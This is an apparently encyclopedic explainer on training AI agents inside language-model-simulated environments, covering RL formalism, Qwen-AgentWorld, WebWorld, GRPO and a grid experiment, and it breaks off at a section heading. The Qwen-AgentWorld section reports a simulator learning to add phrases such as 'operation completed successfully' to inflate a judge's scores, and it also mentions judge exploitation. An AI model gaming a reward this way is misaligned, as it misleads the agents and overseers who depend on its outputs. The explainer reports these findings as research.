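# Large Language Models as Simulated Environments for Training Agents

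## What it means to train an agent inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It can simulate an environment for training a second AI system, called the agent. The agent types an action, such as "open the cupboard", and the language model writes what happens. The agent then reads the reply and acts again. If the exchange also produces a score, the agent can learn from it by trial and error, even though nobody has built or programmed a cupboard.

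The agent is the system that acts, and the simulator is the language model that writes the environment's replies, which many researchers call a "world model". The real environment is the program, website, database or physical setting that the simulator stands in for. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, for example, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained agents for airline and retail customer service on replies generated by a language model, with no connection to a working booking or order system.

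### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and being scored on the results. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, which is what the agent gets to see, and a reward, which is a number that measures success. This cycle repeats until the task ends, and one complete run is called a rollout. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far, and training adjusts the policy so that later rollouts earn more reward. Programmers usually put the environment behind a standard interface, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a few commands: "reset" starts a new run, and "step" accepts the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. The environment behind these commands can be a physics engine, a live website, or a language model.

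*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, because agents rarely see everything that matters. At each step the environment is in a state s, and this state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. The agent sees only an observation that depends on s, and the facts it has not seen make up the hidden state. Its policy must therefore choose actions using the history h, which is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a factor γ at each step.

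A short household task shows how this looks when everything is text.

| Text | Who writes it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Put a clean mug on the desk in the study. | Experimenter | Instruction |
| You are in the kitchen. You see a closed cupboard, a sink and a door to the study. | Simulator | First observation |
| Open the cupboard. | Agent | Action |
| Inside are four plates and a mug with a coffee stain. | Simulator | Observation, reward 0 |
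| Wash the mug in the sink. | Agent | Action |
| The stain comes off. You are holding a clean, wet mug. | Simulator | Observation, reward 0 |
| Carry the mug to the study and put it on the desk. | Agent | Action |
| The mug is on the desk. | Simulator | Observation, reward 1, end of the rollout |

A conventional household simulator would have stored the mug, its location and its stain in a data structure before the agent's first move. In this rollout, the language model generated the mug when the agent opened the cupboard, and the only record of it after that was one sentence in the text history.

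Formally, the simulator is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward:

q(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | g, hₜ, aₜ)

Here g is the instruction, hₜ the history up to step t, aₜ the agent's latest action, oₜ₊₁ the observation that follows and rₜ the reward. q is a distribution because the same action can get different replies. For example, a cupboard that has something in it in one run may be empty in the next. The probability of everything after the first observation is the product, over all steps, of the policy π(aₜ | g, hₜ) and q(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | g, hₜ, aₜ). In the basic arrangement, training changes π but not q.

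Making up the contents of a cupboard at the last moment sounds like cheating, but in principle it is harmless. Write b(s | g, hₜ) for the probability that the hidden state is s, given the instruction and the history, and E for the real environment's own response probabilities. The distribution that a perfect simulator would match is

q*(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | g, hₜ, aₜ) = Σₛ b(s | g, hₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | g, s, aₜ)

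Suppose 70% of kitchens like this one have a mug in the cupboard. A conventional program would place a mug there at the start with 70% probability. A simulator that matched q* would generate a mug with the same probability, but only when the agent opened the cupboard, and b would then give weight only to states consistent with what the agent saw. By the chain rule of probability, each possible rollout has the same probability under both procedures. In practice, however, a language model only approximates q*, and it has to infer at every step what the earlier text has already established.

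In a simulated environment, the instruction can influence the observations as well as the reward, because it usually sits in the same prompt as everything else. A mug may appear in the cupboard because the task mentioned one, whereas in a real kitchen the instruction affects only the reward.

### Other jobs for the same model

Language models play several roles in this field, and the roles are easy to confuse. The most familiar is the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the reinforcement learning loop first with a language model as the policy, and then with language models also supplying the environment's transitions and rewards. Li, Inan and colleagues' system uses the second arrangement. In their reinforcement learning runs, the agents were small open models from the Qwen family, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tool outputs and judged at the end whether the agent had succeeded.

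A language model can also predict the consequences of an agent's real actions before the agent takes them. For example, a web agent choosing among three links can ask a model what each would lead to, then click the most promising one on the actual site. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) treats this lookahead as a use at inference time, when a finished agent is at work, and distinguishes it from use in training. The same model can serve both purposes, but a bad prediction during lookahead affects only one decision, after which the agent sees the real result, while a bad reply during training has a lasting effect on the agent's policy.

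Finally, a language model can write a program that acts as the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish environments by where the transition happens, either in the model's own computation or in code that the model wrote and a computer executes. Code keeps a mug where the last command left it, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. But a person or a model has to anticipate in code what the agent might try. A language model acting as the environment can describe the result of an action nobody anticipated, such as using the mug as a paperweight.

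### Where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning has long used simulated environments. *GenEnv* (2025) traces them to fields such as robotics, where interaction with the real world is costly. The use of a language model as the simulated environment began with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Nick Walton designed and first released in 2019. The player types any action, and a language model continues the story. The game had nearly every part of the loop above, but a human acted as the agent and there was no reward.

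The proposal to train an agent inside a language model followed in 2020, in a discussion on the LessWrong forum. Ngo (2020) had argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that training environments might hold back artificial general intelligence, since chess, Go and StarCraft had each produced systems with skill in that game and little else. A reader asked in reply what would happen if one trained a reinforcement learning agent in an environment that a GPT-3-like model provided, and gave the example of an agent playing AI Dungeon. The proposal was weakest on the reward, for which the comment offers only guesses, such as gold, experience points or level.

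Another reader of Ngo's post did not accept that environments were the problem. The reader pointed out that the lack of a good simulator had never held back work on Go, and that researchers still had plenty of environments their agents could not master. Ngo replied that his claim was about the coming decades and was much weaker as a description of 2020. The objection applies less to agents that do office work or handle customer accounts, because the rules of that work are spread over thousands of systems that nobody has packaged for training.

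Leo Gao's essay *Building AGI Using Language Models*, also from 2020, started from the same intuition, but its agent uses the language model to plan by lookahead and never trains inside it. Gao reasoned that a model that predicts text well enough must have learned a good deal about how the world works, so one can ask it what would happen next. His design has the language model list possible actions, estimate the reward that each sequence of actions would bring, and search the resulting tree for the best sequence. Gao called the design a thought experiment and judged GPT-3 not good enough at modelling the world to run it.

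*AI Charades* (Frans, 2021) draws the correspondence with an environment most explicitly, again for human players. The player must get the model to guess a secret word without mentioning it. The player's text is the action. The game then appends a fixed phrase, "The word I am thinking of is", and the model's probabilities for the next word are the observation. The score depends on how high the secret word ranks. The model was GPT-2, with no further training. Frans noted that much of the challenge was finding phrases that influenced this particular model, and that another model would have related but distinct dynamics. That makes the party game fun, but it is a hazard for an agent that must later work elsewhere, because skill at influencing GPT-2 does not amount to skill at other tasks.

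The word "simulator" became common in AI safety largely through *Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous writer then at the company Conjecture. Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The model is a rule that advances a situation one step at a time, and the characters and places in the text change according to that rule. On this view, it is a mistake to attribute a character's beliefs or goals to the model, just as we wouldn't attribute a person's beliefs or goals to the laws of physics. Janus also described such simulations as "lazily-rendered" because a page of text leaves most of the scene open, and the model fills in details as they come up, as it did with the mug.

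Janus uses the term more broadly than this field does, to cover everything a predictive model generates, including agents. The essay also concerns models trained only to predict text. A simulator such as o4-mini has had extensive further training to follow instructions and reason, so it only partly fits claims about what pure prediction rewards.

### Why interest grew in 2025 and 2026

None of this early work involved training an agent. Li, Wang and colleagues arrange the later work by date and find that it expanded rapidly from 2025 onward. This is partly because agents are increasingly language models themselves. They read and write text, and much of what they encounter (webpages, terminal output, replies from other programs) is text or can be converted to it. A simulator for such an agent therefore only needs to produce text, whereas one for a robot would need to produce forces and images.

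Agents are trained inside language models largely because the alternatives are expensive and risky. Li, Jin and colleagues list high cost, safety risks and privacy among the obstacles to learning in the real world, and add that real situations cannot be reproduced, which makes failures especially serious. Their example is a driving system that learns by steering a real car on real roads, which is both slow and dangerous. Similarly, an agent that learns to use office software by trial and error will at some point send the wrong email or delete the wrong customer's record, and some of those actions cannot be undone.

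Training in a hand-built replica avoids damage to the real system, but replicas take labour to build, and each covers only the situations its builders thought of. Li, Inan and colleagues argue that these limits matter most for simple tasks in messy surroundings, such as running a vending machine or moving a document through an office. Each step takes little reasoning, but the agent needs practice with many tools, data formats and odd cases. Every new hand-built environment requires more engineering, whereas with a language model the experimenter writes a new description.

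How much this saves is open to dispute. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) report in *EnvSimBench*, a test of how well language models simulate environments, that faulty replies corrupt the rewards agents learn from and add to the construction costs the method was meant to remove.

### Consistency and truthfulness

Liu and colleagues name three kinds of fault: hallucinations, logical inconsistencies and silent drift in the state of the world. These are failures of either consistency or truthfulness. A simulator is consistent when its responses agree with each other and with a single hidden state throughout a rollout, and that state changes only through the agent's actions or the world's own rules. A simulator is truthful when its responses agree with how the real environment, or the world, behaves.

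Either can hold without the other:

- Consistent but untruthful: whenever the agent heats water, in any pan and on any day, it boils at 50 °C at sea level.
- Truthful but inconsistent: the agent finds the only mug in the cupboard, leaves it there, and later finds it in the dishwasher.

In the second example, each reply could describe a real kitchen, but the whole sequence could not. Events in a real kitchen are consistent with each other, so a simulator that is truthful over a whole rollout is also consistent. It can be truthful but inconsistent only if truthfulness is judged one reply at a time. A consistent simulator can still be untruthful, because it may keep perfect track of a world that works by the wrong rules.

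Li, Inan and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, in which an agent requests an airline customer's record and the simulator has no such record. According to the simulator's written reasoning, the reservation details already in the conversation constrain part of the answer, and it can fill the remaining fields with plausible data. It then supplies an email address, a street address in New York and a date of birth. To be consistent, the simulator must give the same date of birth the next time the agent looks. Because the customer does not exist, no date of birth is correct, so truthfulness has to mean that a real airline's system would return a record of this form and would respond in the same way to what the agent does with it.

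## How the language model generates the environment's responses

The simulator produces each reply through ordinary text generation. A program assembles a prompt describing the environment and everything that has happened in it so far, the language model continues the text, and the program passes part of the continuation to the agent. The quality of the reply depends on the prompt and on how developers trained the model.

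### One turn, step by step

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, describe such a prompt in detail in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which is also the name of the simulator they trained. The prompt begins with up to five components that stay the same for the whole rollout, followed by the history and the agent's latest action. The table shows each part for a constructed example in which a customer wants a refund for a flight and a customer service agent looks up the booking.

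| Part of the prompt | Contents in the airline example |
|---|---|
| Task description | Act as an airline's booking system and reply to each tool call exactly as the real system would. An unknown booking number returns an error. |
| Action space | Three tools: get_customer, get_booking and cancel_booking. Each takes an identifier and returns JSON, a standard text format for structured data. |
| Initial state | Today is 11 May 2026. Booking QX7M2K belongs to customer C-2081: basic economy, Chicago to Denver on 14 May, $212, purchase date 8 May. |
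| Demonstrations | One successful lookup of another booking, and one failed lookup with its error message. |
| Simulation instruction | The agent should refuse the refund, because basic economy is refundable only for 24 hours. No reply may reveal this. |
| History | The agent called get_customer, and the reply listed a card ending in 4417. |
| Latest action | get_booking("QX7M2K") |

The initial state contains information hidden from the agent. Developers can leave out both it and the simulation instruction, but the simulator then has to make up more of the environment as it goes. Zuo and colleagues found that agents gained less from training when the initial state lacked detail.

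Many simulators write out a chain of reasoning before the reply. Here the reasoning has to establish that the booking exists, and that the customer number and card must match what the agent has already seen. The prompt does not give a flight number or a time of purchase, so the simulator has to make them up. It also has to work out what a booking system would leave unsaid. A real system returns the fare class, but it does not add that the customer is owed nothing. A suitable reply would be:

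```
{"booking_id": "QX7M2K", "customer_id": "C-2081",
 "cabin": "basic_economy", "route": "ORD-DEN",
 "date": "2026-05-14", "flight": "482", "price_usd": 212,
 "card_last4": "4417", "created_at": "2026-05-08T16:22:09"}
```

A program then removes the reasoning, so that the agent sees only the reply. The program can also test whether the JSON is valid and has the right fields, but checking the content is harder. Developers training or testing the simulator can compare its replies with recordings of real systems, and Zuo and colleagues apply a different standard to each kind of content. Anything that the prompt and history determine, such as the fare class, must match the recording exactly. Details of the environment that the simulator could not know, such as the flight number, only need to be plausible. Timestamps and similar data need a valid format and a sensible range. When an agent is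 practising in an invented airline, there is no recording to compare with, and the format check does not catch a wrong fare class.

Zuo and colleagues examined 129 of their simulator's reasoning traces, all from curated demonstrations. The traces contained "Wait!" 1,347 times, about ten times per turn, usually before a correction. In one terminal example, the simulator had to predict the result of a command that fetches a page from a local server and passes it to a JSON formatter. It reasoned that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening on the port. It concluded that the fetch would fail silently and that the formatter would receive empty input and raise a particular error. In another example, the agent's program used a random number generator with a fixed seed. The simulator could not work out the numbers by reasoning, so it settled for output in the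 right format.

The traces also include reasoning about what to withhold. For search tasks, the simulator's prompt contains the answer the agent is looking for and an instruction not to leak it. When the agent's query was unrelated to that answer, the simulator identified the mismatch and left the answer out of the search results. A real search engine doesn't have this problem, because it has no record of what the user is supposed to find. A simulator that leaked the answer would reward the agent for a poor query.

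### Prompting a general model

Developers can obtain a simulator by prompting a general model, fine-tuning a model on recordings, or using reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions. All three kinds of simulator can be written as q_θ(oₜ₊₁ | c, hₜ, aₜ), where c is the fixed part of the prompt and θ is the model's parameters. The expression omits the reward because these systems usually leave scoring to a separate check.

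With a general model, θ stays as it is and the developer can only choose c. If recordings of the real environment are available, the goal is

c* = argmax_c E[S(ô, o)], with ô drawn from q_θ(· | c, hₜ, aₜ)

where o is the real next observation, ô the simulated one, and S a score for how well they agree. Zuo and colleagues automated this search when they wrote prompts for their own simulator. One model drafted a prompt, the simulator used it to predict real recordings, a judge model scored the predictions, and the first model revised the prompt in light of the errors. Twelve parallel runs of ten cycles each produced templates from about 30 to about 1,100 lines long, which people then reviewed.

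Without recordings, a developer has no S, and nothing in the process rewards truthfulness. Even with recordings, a prompt can only bring out what the model has already learned or supply facts in its own text. UI-Simulator, a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues that simulates user interfaces, supplies facts in the prompt. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prompted GPT-4o-mini with retrieval, meaning that the system looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. UI-Simulator also directs its simulations toward tasks the agent handles badly. Li, Inan and colleagues' simulator also uses a prompted model, o4-mini.

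### Fine-tuning on recordings

A developer with many recordings can change θ instead. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the real responses become more probable, by minimising

L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log q_θ(oₜ₊₁ | c, hₜ, aₜ)]

where the expectation runs over recorded interactions. Xiao and colleagues used this objective for WebWorld, a family of website simulators with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their simulator reads and writes web pages mainly as accessibility trees, which are text outlines of a page's buttons, fields and labels. Earlier web simulators, such as DreamGym, had learned from at most about 70,000 trajectories, mostly from benchmark sites. Xiao and colleagues sent crawlers to click at random on the open web, which yielded 293,000 trajectories. Agents that set their own goals added 38,000, and agents with assigned tasks another 94,000. Conversions to other formats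 and auxiliary data brought the total to 1.06 million. A final round of training on only 1,000 examples with written reasoning taught the model to reason before it predicts, and ten times as many examples gave slightly worse results.

Xiao and colleagues tested WebWorld on their own benchmark, where GPT-4o judges whether a predicted page reflects the effect of the action. The largest WebWorld model scored 71.0% for factuality, against 71.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40.1% for Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. They attribute the low scores of open models to mismatched output formats, so it is unclear how much of WebWorld's advantage over them comes from better knowledge of websites. Their test on agents is more convincing. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 successful trajectories generated with WebWorld, its success rate rose from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic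 website tasks, and from 49.4% to 59.3% on the simpler tasks of MiniWoB++.

A web page may contain thousands of words while a click changes only one menu, so a simulator that predicts the whole next page mostly copies the old one. Some developers therefore train the model to predict only the change. Li, Wang and colleagues report that this suits large, repetitive observations, while full prediction suits text games and code, where each reply is short and has to stand alone. The agent still needs a complete page, so a simulator that predicts changes has to apply each one to the old page before the agent can continue.

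The loss in supervised fine-tuning adds up errors over tokens (words and word fragments), without measuring how much each mistake matters to the task. In the airline example, writing "economy" instead of "basic_economy" adds an error of only a token or two, but it changes whether the agent should grant the refund. A correct reply with its fields in a different order can increase the loss more. During training, the history hₜ also comes from recordings of the real environment. In use, it fills up with the simulator's own replies, and the loss does not reward the simulator for staying consistent with them.

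Removing data from the recordings can also affect the model's responses. Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to generate overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. They do not explain why, but their filtering may have contributed, because it left few failed actions in the training data. They removed steps in which an action changed nothing on the page, to get rid of loading failures, and kept only successful trajectories from the agents with assigned tasks.

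### Rewarding predictions that come close

Reinforcement learning lets the model generate a whole reply and then scores it against the real one. The objective has the form

J(θ) = E[R(ô, o)] − β · KL(q_θ ‖ q_ref)

where R is the reward for the prediction and the second term penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point q_ref. Here reinforcement learning trains the model to predict the environment, and it is separate from the reinforcement learning that later trains an agent inside the simulator.

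Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, propose a simple R. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up pointing in similar directions. Their reward is

R(ô, o) = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ô), E(o)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

where E is the embedding model, cos measures how closely the two directions agree, and τ is a fixed threshold. A prediction with the right meaning in different words can therefore earn full reward, with no human labels and no judge.

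The method trains the agent's own model to predict the environment's responses, rather than training a separate simulator. The agent first acts in the real environment. For each step, the model is then given the history and the action, and writes a group of predictions of what came next. Training compares each prediction's reward with the group's average and makes the better predictions more likely. If every prediction in a group succeeds, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing, so Yu and colleagues discard most of the easy examples. Afterwards the same model goes back to choosing actions.

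The tests used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and Qwen3-8B for τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction with the embedding reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
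| Supervised prediction, then task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Embedding reward, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

On τ²-bench, learning to predict the environment's responses helped as much as learning from task success, although the model received no feedback on whether it had completed a task. On ALFWorld, it helped much less than learning from task success but was still useful preparation for it. A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1% on τ²-bench and 32.2% on ALFWorld, so the gains came from learning to predict. Invalid tool calls on τ²-bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

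Success on ALFWorld depended heavily on the choice of reward. It fell to 3.6% when a language model judged the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 14.5% when the judge could only answer yes or no. Yu and colleagues found that the judge sometimes rewarded replies that exploited its weaknesses. Supervised prediction also damaged the model's general knowledge more than training with the embedding reward did. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, the ALFWorld model dropped from 77.3% to 67.2% with supervised training and to 74.9% with the embedding reward. This would matter for a simulator, which needs general knowledge to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. However, the main results measure how well a model acts, so they don't establish which training method makes the most faithful simulator.

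RLVR-World, a 2025 system by Wu and colleagues, trains a separate model. According to Yu and colleagues, it starts with supervised fine-tuning and then applies reinforcement learning, using hand-written rules that check things such as how many properties of the state the model predicted correctly. Such rules would catch a wrong fare class in a booking record. A reward based on embedding similarity could easily miss it, because two records that differ only in fare class may have embeddings close enough to earn the same reward. However, someone has to write the rules for each environment, and the model earns no reward for correctly predicting a property that no rule covers.

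Unlike supervised learning, rewarding closeness also fails to preserve how often each outcome occurs. Suppose again that 70% of kitchens have a mug in the cupboard, and that the simulator generates one with probability p. The supervised loss, −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.7, the correct frequency. If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The reward therefore favours a simulator in which every cupboard has a mug, and an agent trained there would get no practice at looking elsewhere. The penalty for drifting from q_ref only partly counteracts this.

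### How Qwen-AgentWorld combines these methods

Zuo and colleagues trained a single model to simulate seven kinds of environment, using supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. They made it in two sizes, with 35 and 397 billion parameters. The table lists each environment with the best score any model achieved on AgentWorldBench, their test of 2,170 predictions against real recordings. GPT-5.2 rates each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100.

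| Environment | Agent's action | Simulator's reply | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (through the Model Context Protocol) | Tool call in JSON | Tool response | 70.1, GPT-5.4 |
| Web search | Query, or request for a page | Results or page text | 37.8, Qwen-AgentWorld |
| Terminal | Commands and keystrokes | Terminal output | 59.2, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Software engineering | Reading, editing and running code | File contents and program output | 68.5, Qwen-AgentWorld |
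| Android | Taps, swipes and typing | Text description of the screen | 61.7, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Websites | Clicks and typing | Accessibility tree | 54.7, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Desktop operating systems | Mouse and keyboard | Accessibility tree | 70.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The first stage of training used ordinary next-token prediction on recorded interactions and on texts about law, medicine, finance and other fields, because a simulated hospital system, for example, needs medical facts. Many tool responses just repeat the request, so Zuo and colleagues counted only 5% of the tokens in those turns toward the loss. The second stage taught the model to reason before it replies. A general reasoning model wrote three attempts at each prediction, a judge picked the best, and 7,094 examples met the quality threshold.

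The final stage was reinforcement learning on a pool of 92,308 recordings. Nine tenths of the reward came from a judge model that applied the same five criteria, and one tenth came from programs that checked whether a reply was correct. During this stage, the simulator learned to raise the judge's scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An agent would have taken that phrase as a fact about the environment. Zuo and colleagues countered this with the programs, which such phrases do not sway, and by instructing the judge to require an exact match wherever the content is determined. They also tried asking the judge whether a reply could have come from a real environment, but training with that reward brought little improvement. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real response, the judge chose between them arbitrarily.

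The larger model scored 58.7 overall, up from 54.7 for the Qwen model it started from, and the smaller rose from 47.7 to 56.4. Training helped considerably, but the larger model finished only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, a general model that scored 58.3 and for which Zuo and colleagues report no simulator training. Qwen-AgentWorld came first in only two of the seven environments. Factuality was the weakest of the five criteria. The smaller model's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 during reinforcement learning, on a scale from 1 to 5.

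Zuo and colleagues' larger model ranked lower on a separate set of tests, which relied mainly on programs to check the replies. It scored 67.1%, which puts it fourth in their results, behind GPT-5.4 (72.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they write that it came second. It still improved on its starting model, which scored 60.0%. On search, the judge's score rose from 30.8 to 37.8, while accuracy on the program-based tests fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. Most of the training reward came from a judge, so this is a reason to doubt that a higher judge score always means a better simulator.

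Zuo and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal recordings alone, starting from another Qwen model. Scores rose by 14.2 points on the terminal, and also by 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on tools. They conclude that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps of training, which is very fast for learning new facts about the world. The model may have learned in part to apply knowledge it already had, or to write in a way the judge scores highly.

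### Agents trained with Qwen-AgentWorld

The gap between Qwen-AgentWorld and a general model was wider when each served as the simulator for training an agent. Zuo and colleagues generated 4,000 simulated tasks in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents handle email, files and schedules, and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent on them. Qwen-AgentWorld had not been trained on OpenClaw. With it as the simulator, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two benchmarks of such tasks. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator, the scores barely changed, at 66.7 and 47.8.

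Training on simulated tool use improved the agent only when the simulator had detailed instructions. Without them, the agent's success rate on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in 32 applications, fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. With them, it rose to 36.1%, and the success rate on MCPMark, a similar benchmark, rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. The instructions made the tasks harder, for example by having the simulator inject errors and withhold intermediate results. They also specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and which final state counted as success, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of harder practice from the benefit of a better-informed simulator.

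To train a search agent, Zuo and colleagues had the simulator invent fictional worlds, so that the agent could not answer from memory. Each of the 1,000 worlds had a database of 300 to 500 rows, which the simulator used to generate search results and web pages. After 60 training steps, the agent's accuracy score per table cell rose from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a benchmark where agents fill in tables with facts from the real web. The same agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of steps.

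The likely reason is that the simulator, unlike a real search engine, was instructed to keep complete answers out of the result snippets, so the agent had to open the pages. Over training, the agent went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. With the live search engine, whose snippets often contained enough information, the number fell to about 1.5. Opening more pages helps on a benchmark that requires complete tables, but it could waste time on quick factual questions.

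Learning to simulate also improved the model's performance as an agent, in line with Yu and colleagues' result. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on single predictions, without any practice at using tools, and it improved on all seven agent benchmarks they tried. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In the turns where its reasoning on those tasks included a prediction, the prediction was correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before training. In one task, the original and trained models got the same error from a mail server. The trained model correctly predicted that the server would reject the recipient before consulting the routing table, and fixed the list of recipients. The original model predicted the opposite order and kept changing the routing until time ran out.

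### Cost and speed

Figures on cost are scarce. Xiao and colleagues argue that real websites load slowly, limit the rate of requests and often block automated visitors, but they give no measurements comparing WebWorld with real websites on cost or speed. Zuo and colleagues emphasise control over the environment and access to systems that are proprietary or too risky to practise on, and they expressly don't present cost reduction as their reason for using a simulator.

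Data from Qwen-AgentWorld suggest why a simulator may not be cheap. The model often has to process a history of tens of thousands of tokens to produce one reply of a few hundred to a few thousand. The tool-use recordings in its reinforcement learning pool averaged about 63,000 tokens and 29 turns. The simulator also reasons before it replies, sometimes at great length. When an agent asked a simulated terminal for the size of a file, Qwen-AgentWorld counted the text character by character, including the invisible line breaks, and correctly answered 53 bytes. A real terminal returns the size almost instantly. A simulator is more likely to save money where the real environment needs a separate virtual machine for every agent, a paid account, or a person to undo the damage after each attempt.

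## How agents are trained on instructions in the simulated environment

Training an agent in a simulator means repeating four steps many times. The training program picks an instruction, such as "Put a clean mug on the desk in the study." The agent attempts it several times, each in a separate run of the simulator. A judge or a checking program scores each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the agent's parameters to make the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

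None of this requires access to the simulator's parameters. Of the two distributions that produce a rollout, π and q, only π depends on the agent's parameters φ, so the direction of improvement is

∇J(φ) = E[R · Σₜ ∇ log π_φ(aₜ | g, hₜ)]

where R is the rollout's total reward. The simulator's replies affect this sum through the history and the reward, but nobody has to differentiate them. That is why Li, Inan and colleagues could train agents on replies from o4-mini, which OpenAI offers only as a service.

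### Group-relative policy optimisation

Raw rewards make for noisy updates, because success on an easy instruction counts as much as success on a hard one. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares rollouts of the same instruction instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in a rollout. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate. The advantage of rollout i is

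Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the agent attempts the mug task four times and succeeds once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Rollout | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the cupboard, washes the mug, puts it on the desk | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Opens the cupboard, puts the stained mug on the desk | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Opens the cupboard, finds it empty, searches until time runs out | 0 | −0.58 |
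| 4 | Opens the cupboard, washes the mug, leaves it by the sink | 0 | −0.58 |

*VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for scoring individual steps, points out that every action in a rollout receives the same advantage. Comparing rollouts still shows which actions are useful. The agent opens the cupboard in all four, so the advantages for that action cancel and its probability barely changes. It washes the mug in two, whose advantages total +1.15, so washing becomes more likely. Taking the stained mug to the study becomes less likely.

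Rollout 3 shows a problem specific to simulators that make up the world as they go. The agent searched sensibly, but this time the simulator generated an empty cupboard and then never generated a mug anywhere else. With a conventional program, the experimenter could start all four rollouts from the same hidden state, so that differences in reward came from the agent's choices. With a language model, the mug's location can vary by chance between rollouts and affect the reward, unless the prompt fixes where the mug is.

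The full objective, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, also keeps updates small:

J(φ) = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)] − β · KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref)

The objective averages over the agent's tokens. ρ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent produced it, and the last term penalises drift from the reference policy π_ref. Li, Inan and colleagues set the upper limit on ρ at 1.28, so if the agent wrote "wash" with probability 0.30 in rollout 1, raising that probability above 0.384 does not increase the objective further.

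As in Yu and colleagues' training on predictions, the agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards, because the formula gives each one an advantage of zero. A single success in a group of size G has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four rollouts and 3.87 for the sixteen that Li, Inan and colleagues used. On a hard task, one rollout that a judge wrongly passes can therefore have a large effect on training.

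### A first test on a grid

The simplest test of training an agent in a language model's simulation used a world small enough for the researchers to check every reply. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models as World Models*, had language models simulate a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right until it reaches a rewarded square. With 25 squares and four moves, the grid has only 100 transitions to predict. GPT-4, with the rules spelled out in its prompt, was the best of the six simulators. The other simulators' errors clustered at the edges of the grid, where these simulators sometimes blocked legal moves.

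The agent was a small neural network trained with an older relative of GRPO. It followed no instructions and had to discover the goal by trial and error. After training only on GPT-4's replies, it learned the best route to a fixed reward in the corner, and its performance held steady when the researchers moved it to the true grid.

In a harder version, the reward was hidden in a new random square each time, and GPT-4 had to choose the square. An even spread would put 4% of rewards in each square. In 1,000 draws, Sasso and colleagues found that GPT-4 put 61% of the rewards in three squares and none in seven others. The agent still learned to search most of the grid. It then learned to search all of it after far less practice in the true grid than an agent starting from scratch.

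GPT-4 could also play the game directly. It went straight to the reward when the prompt gave the location, but it could not reliably search the whole grid for a hidden reward. So a model's simulation can help produce an agent that does better than the model itself, at least when the agent then gets some practice in the real environment. This may not carry over to an office or an online shop, because their rules are too complex to fit in five lines of a prompt, as the grid's rules did.

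### Where tasks come from

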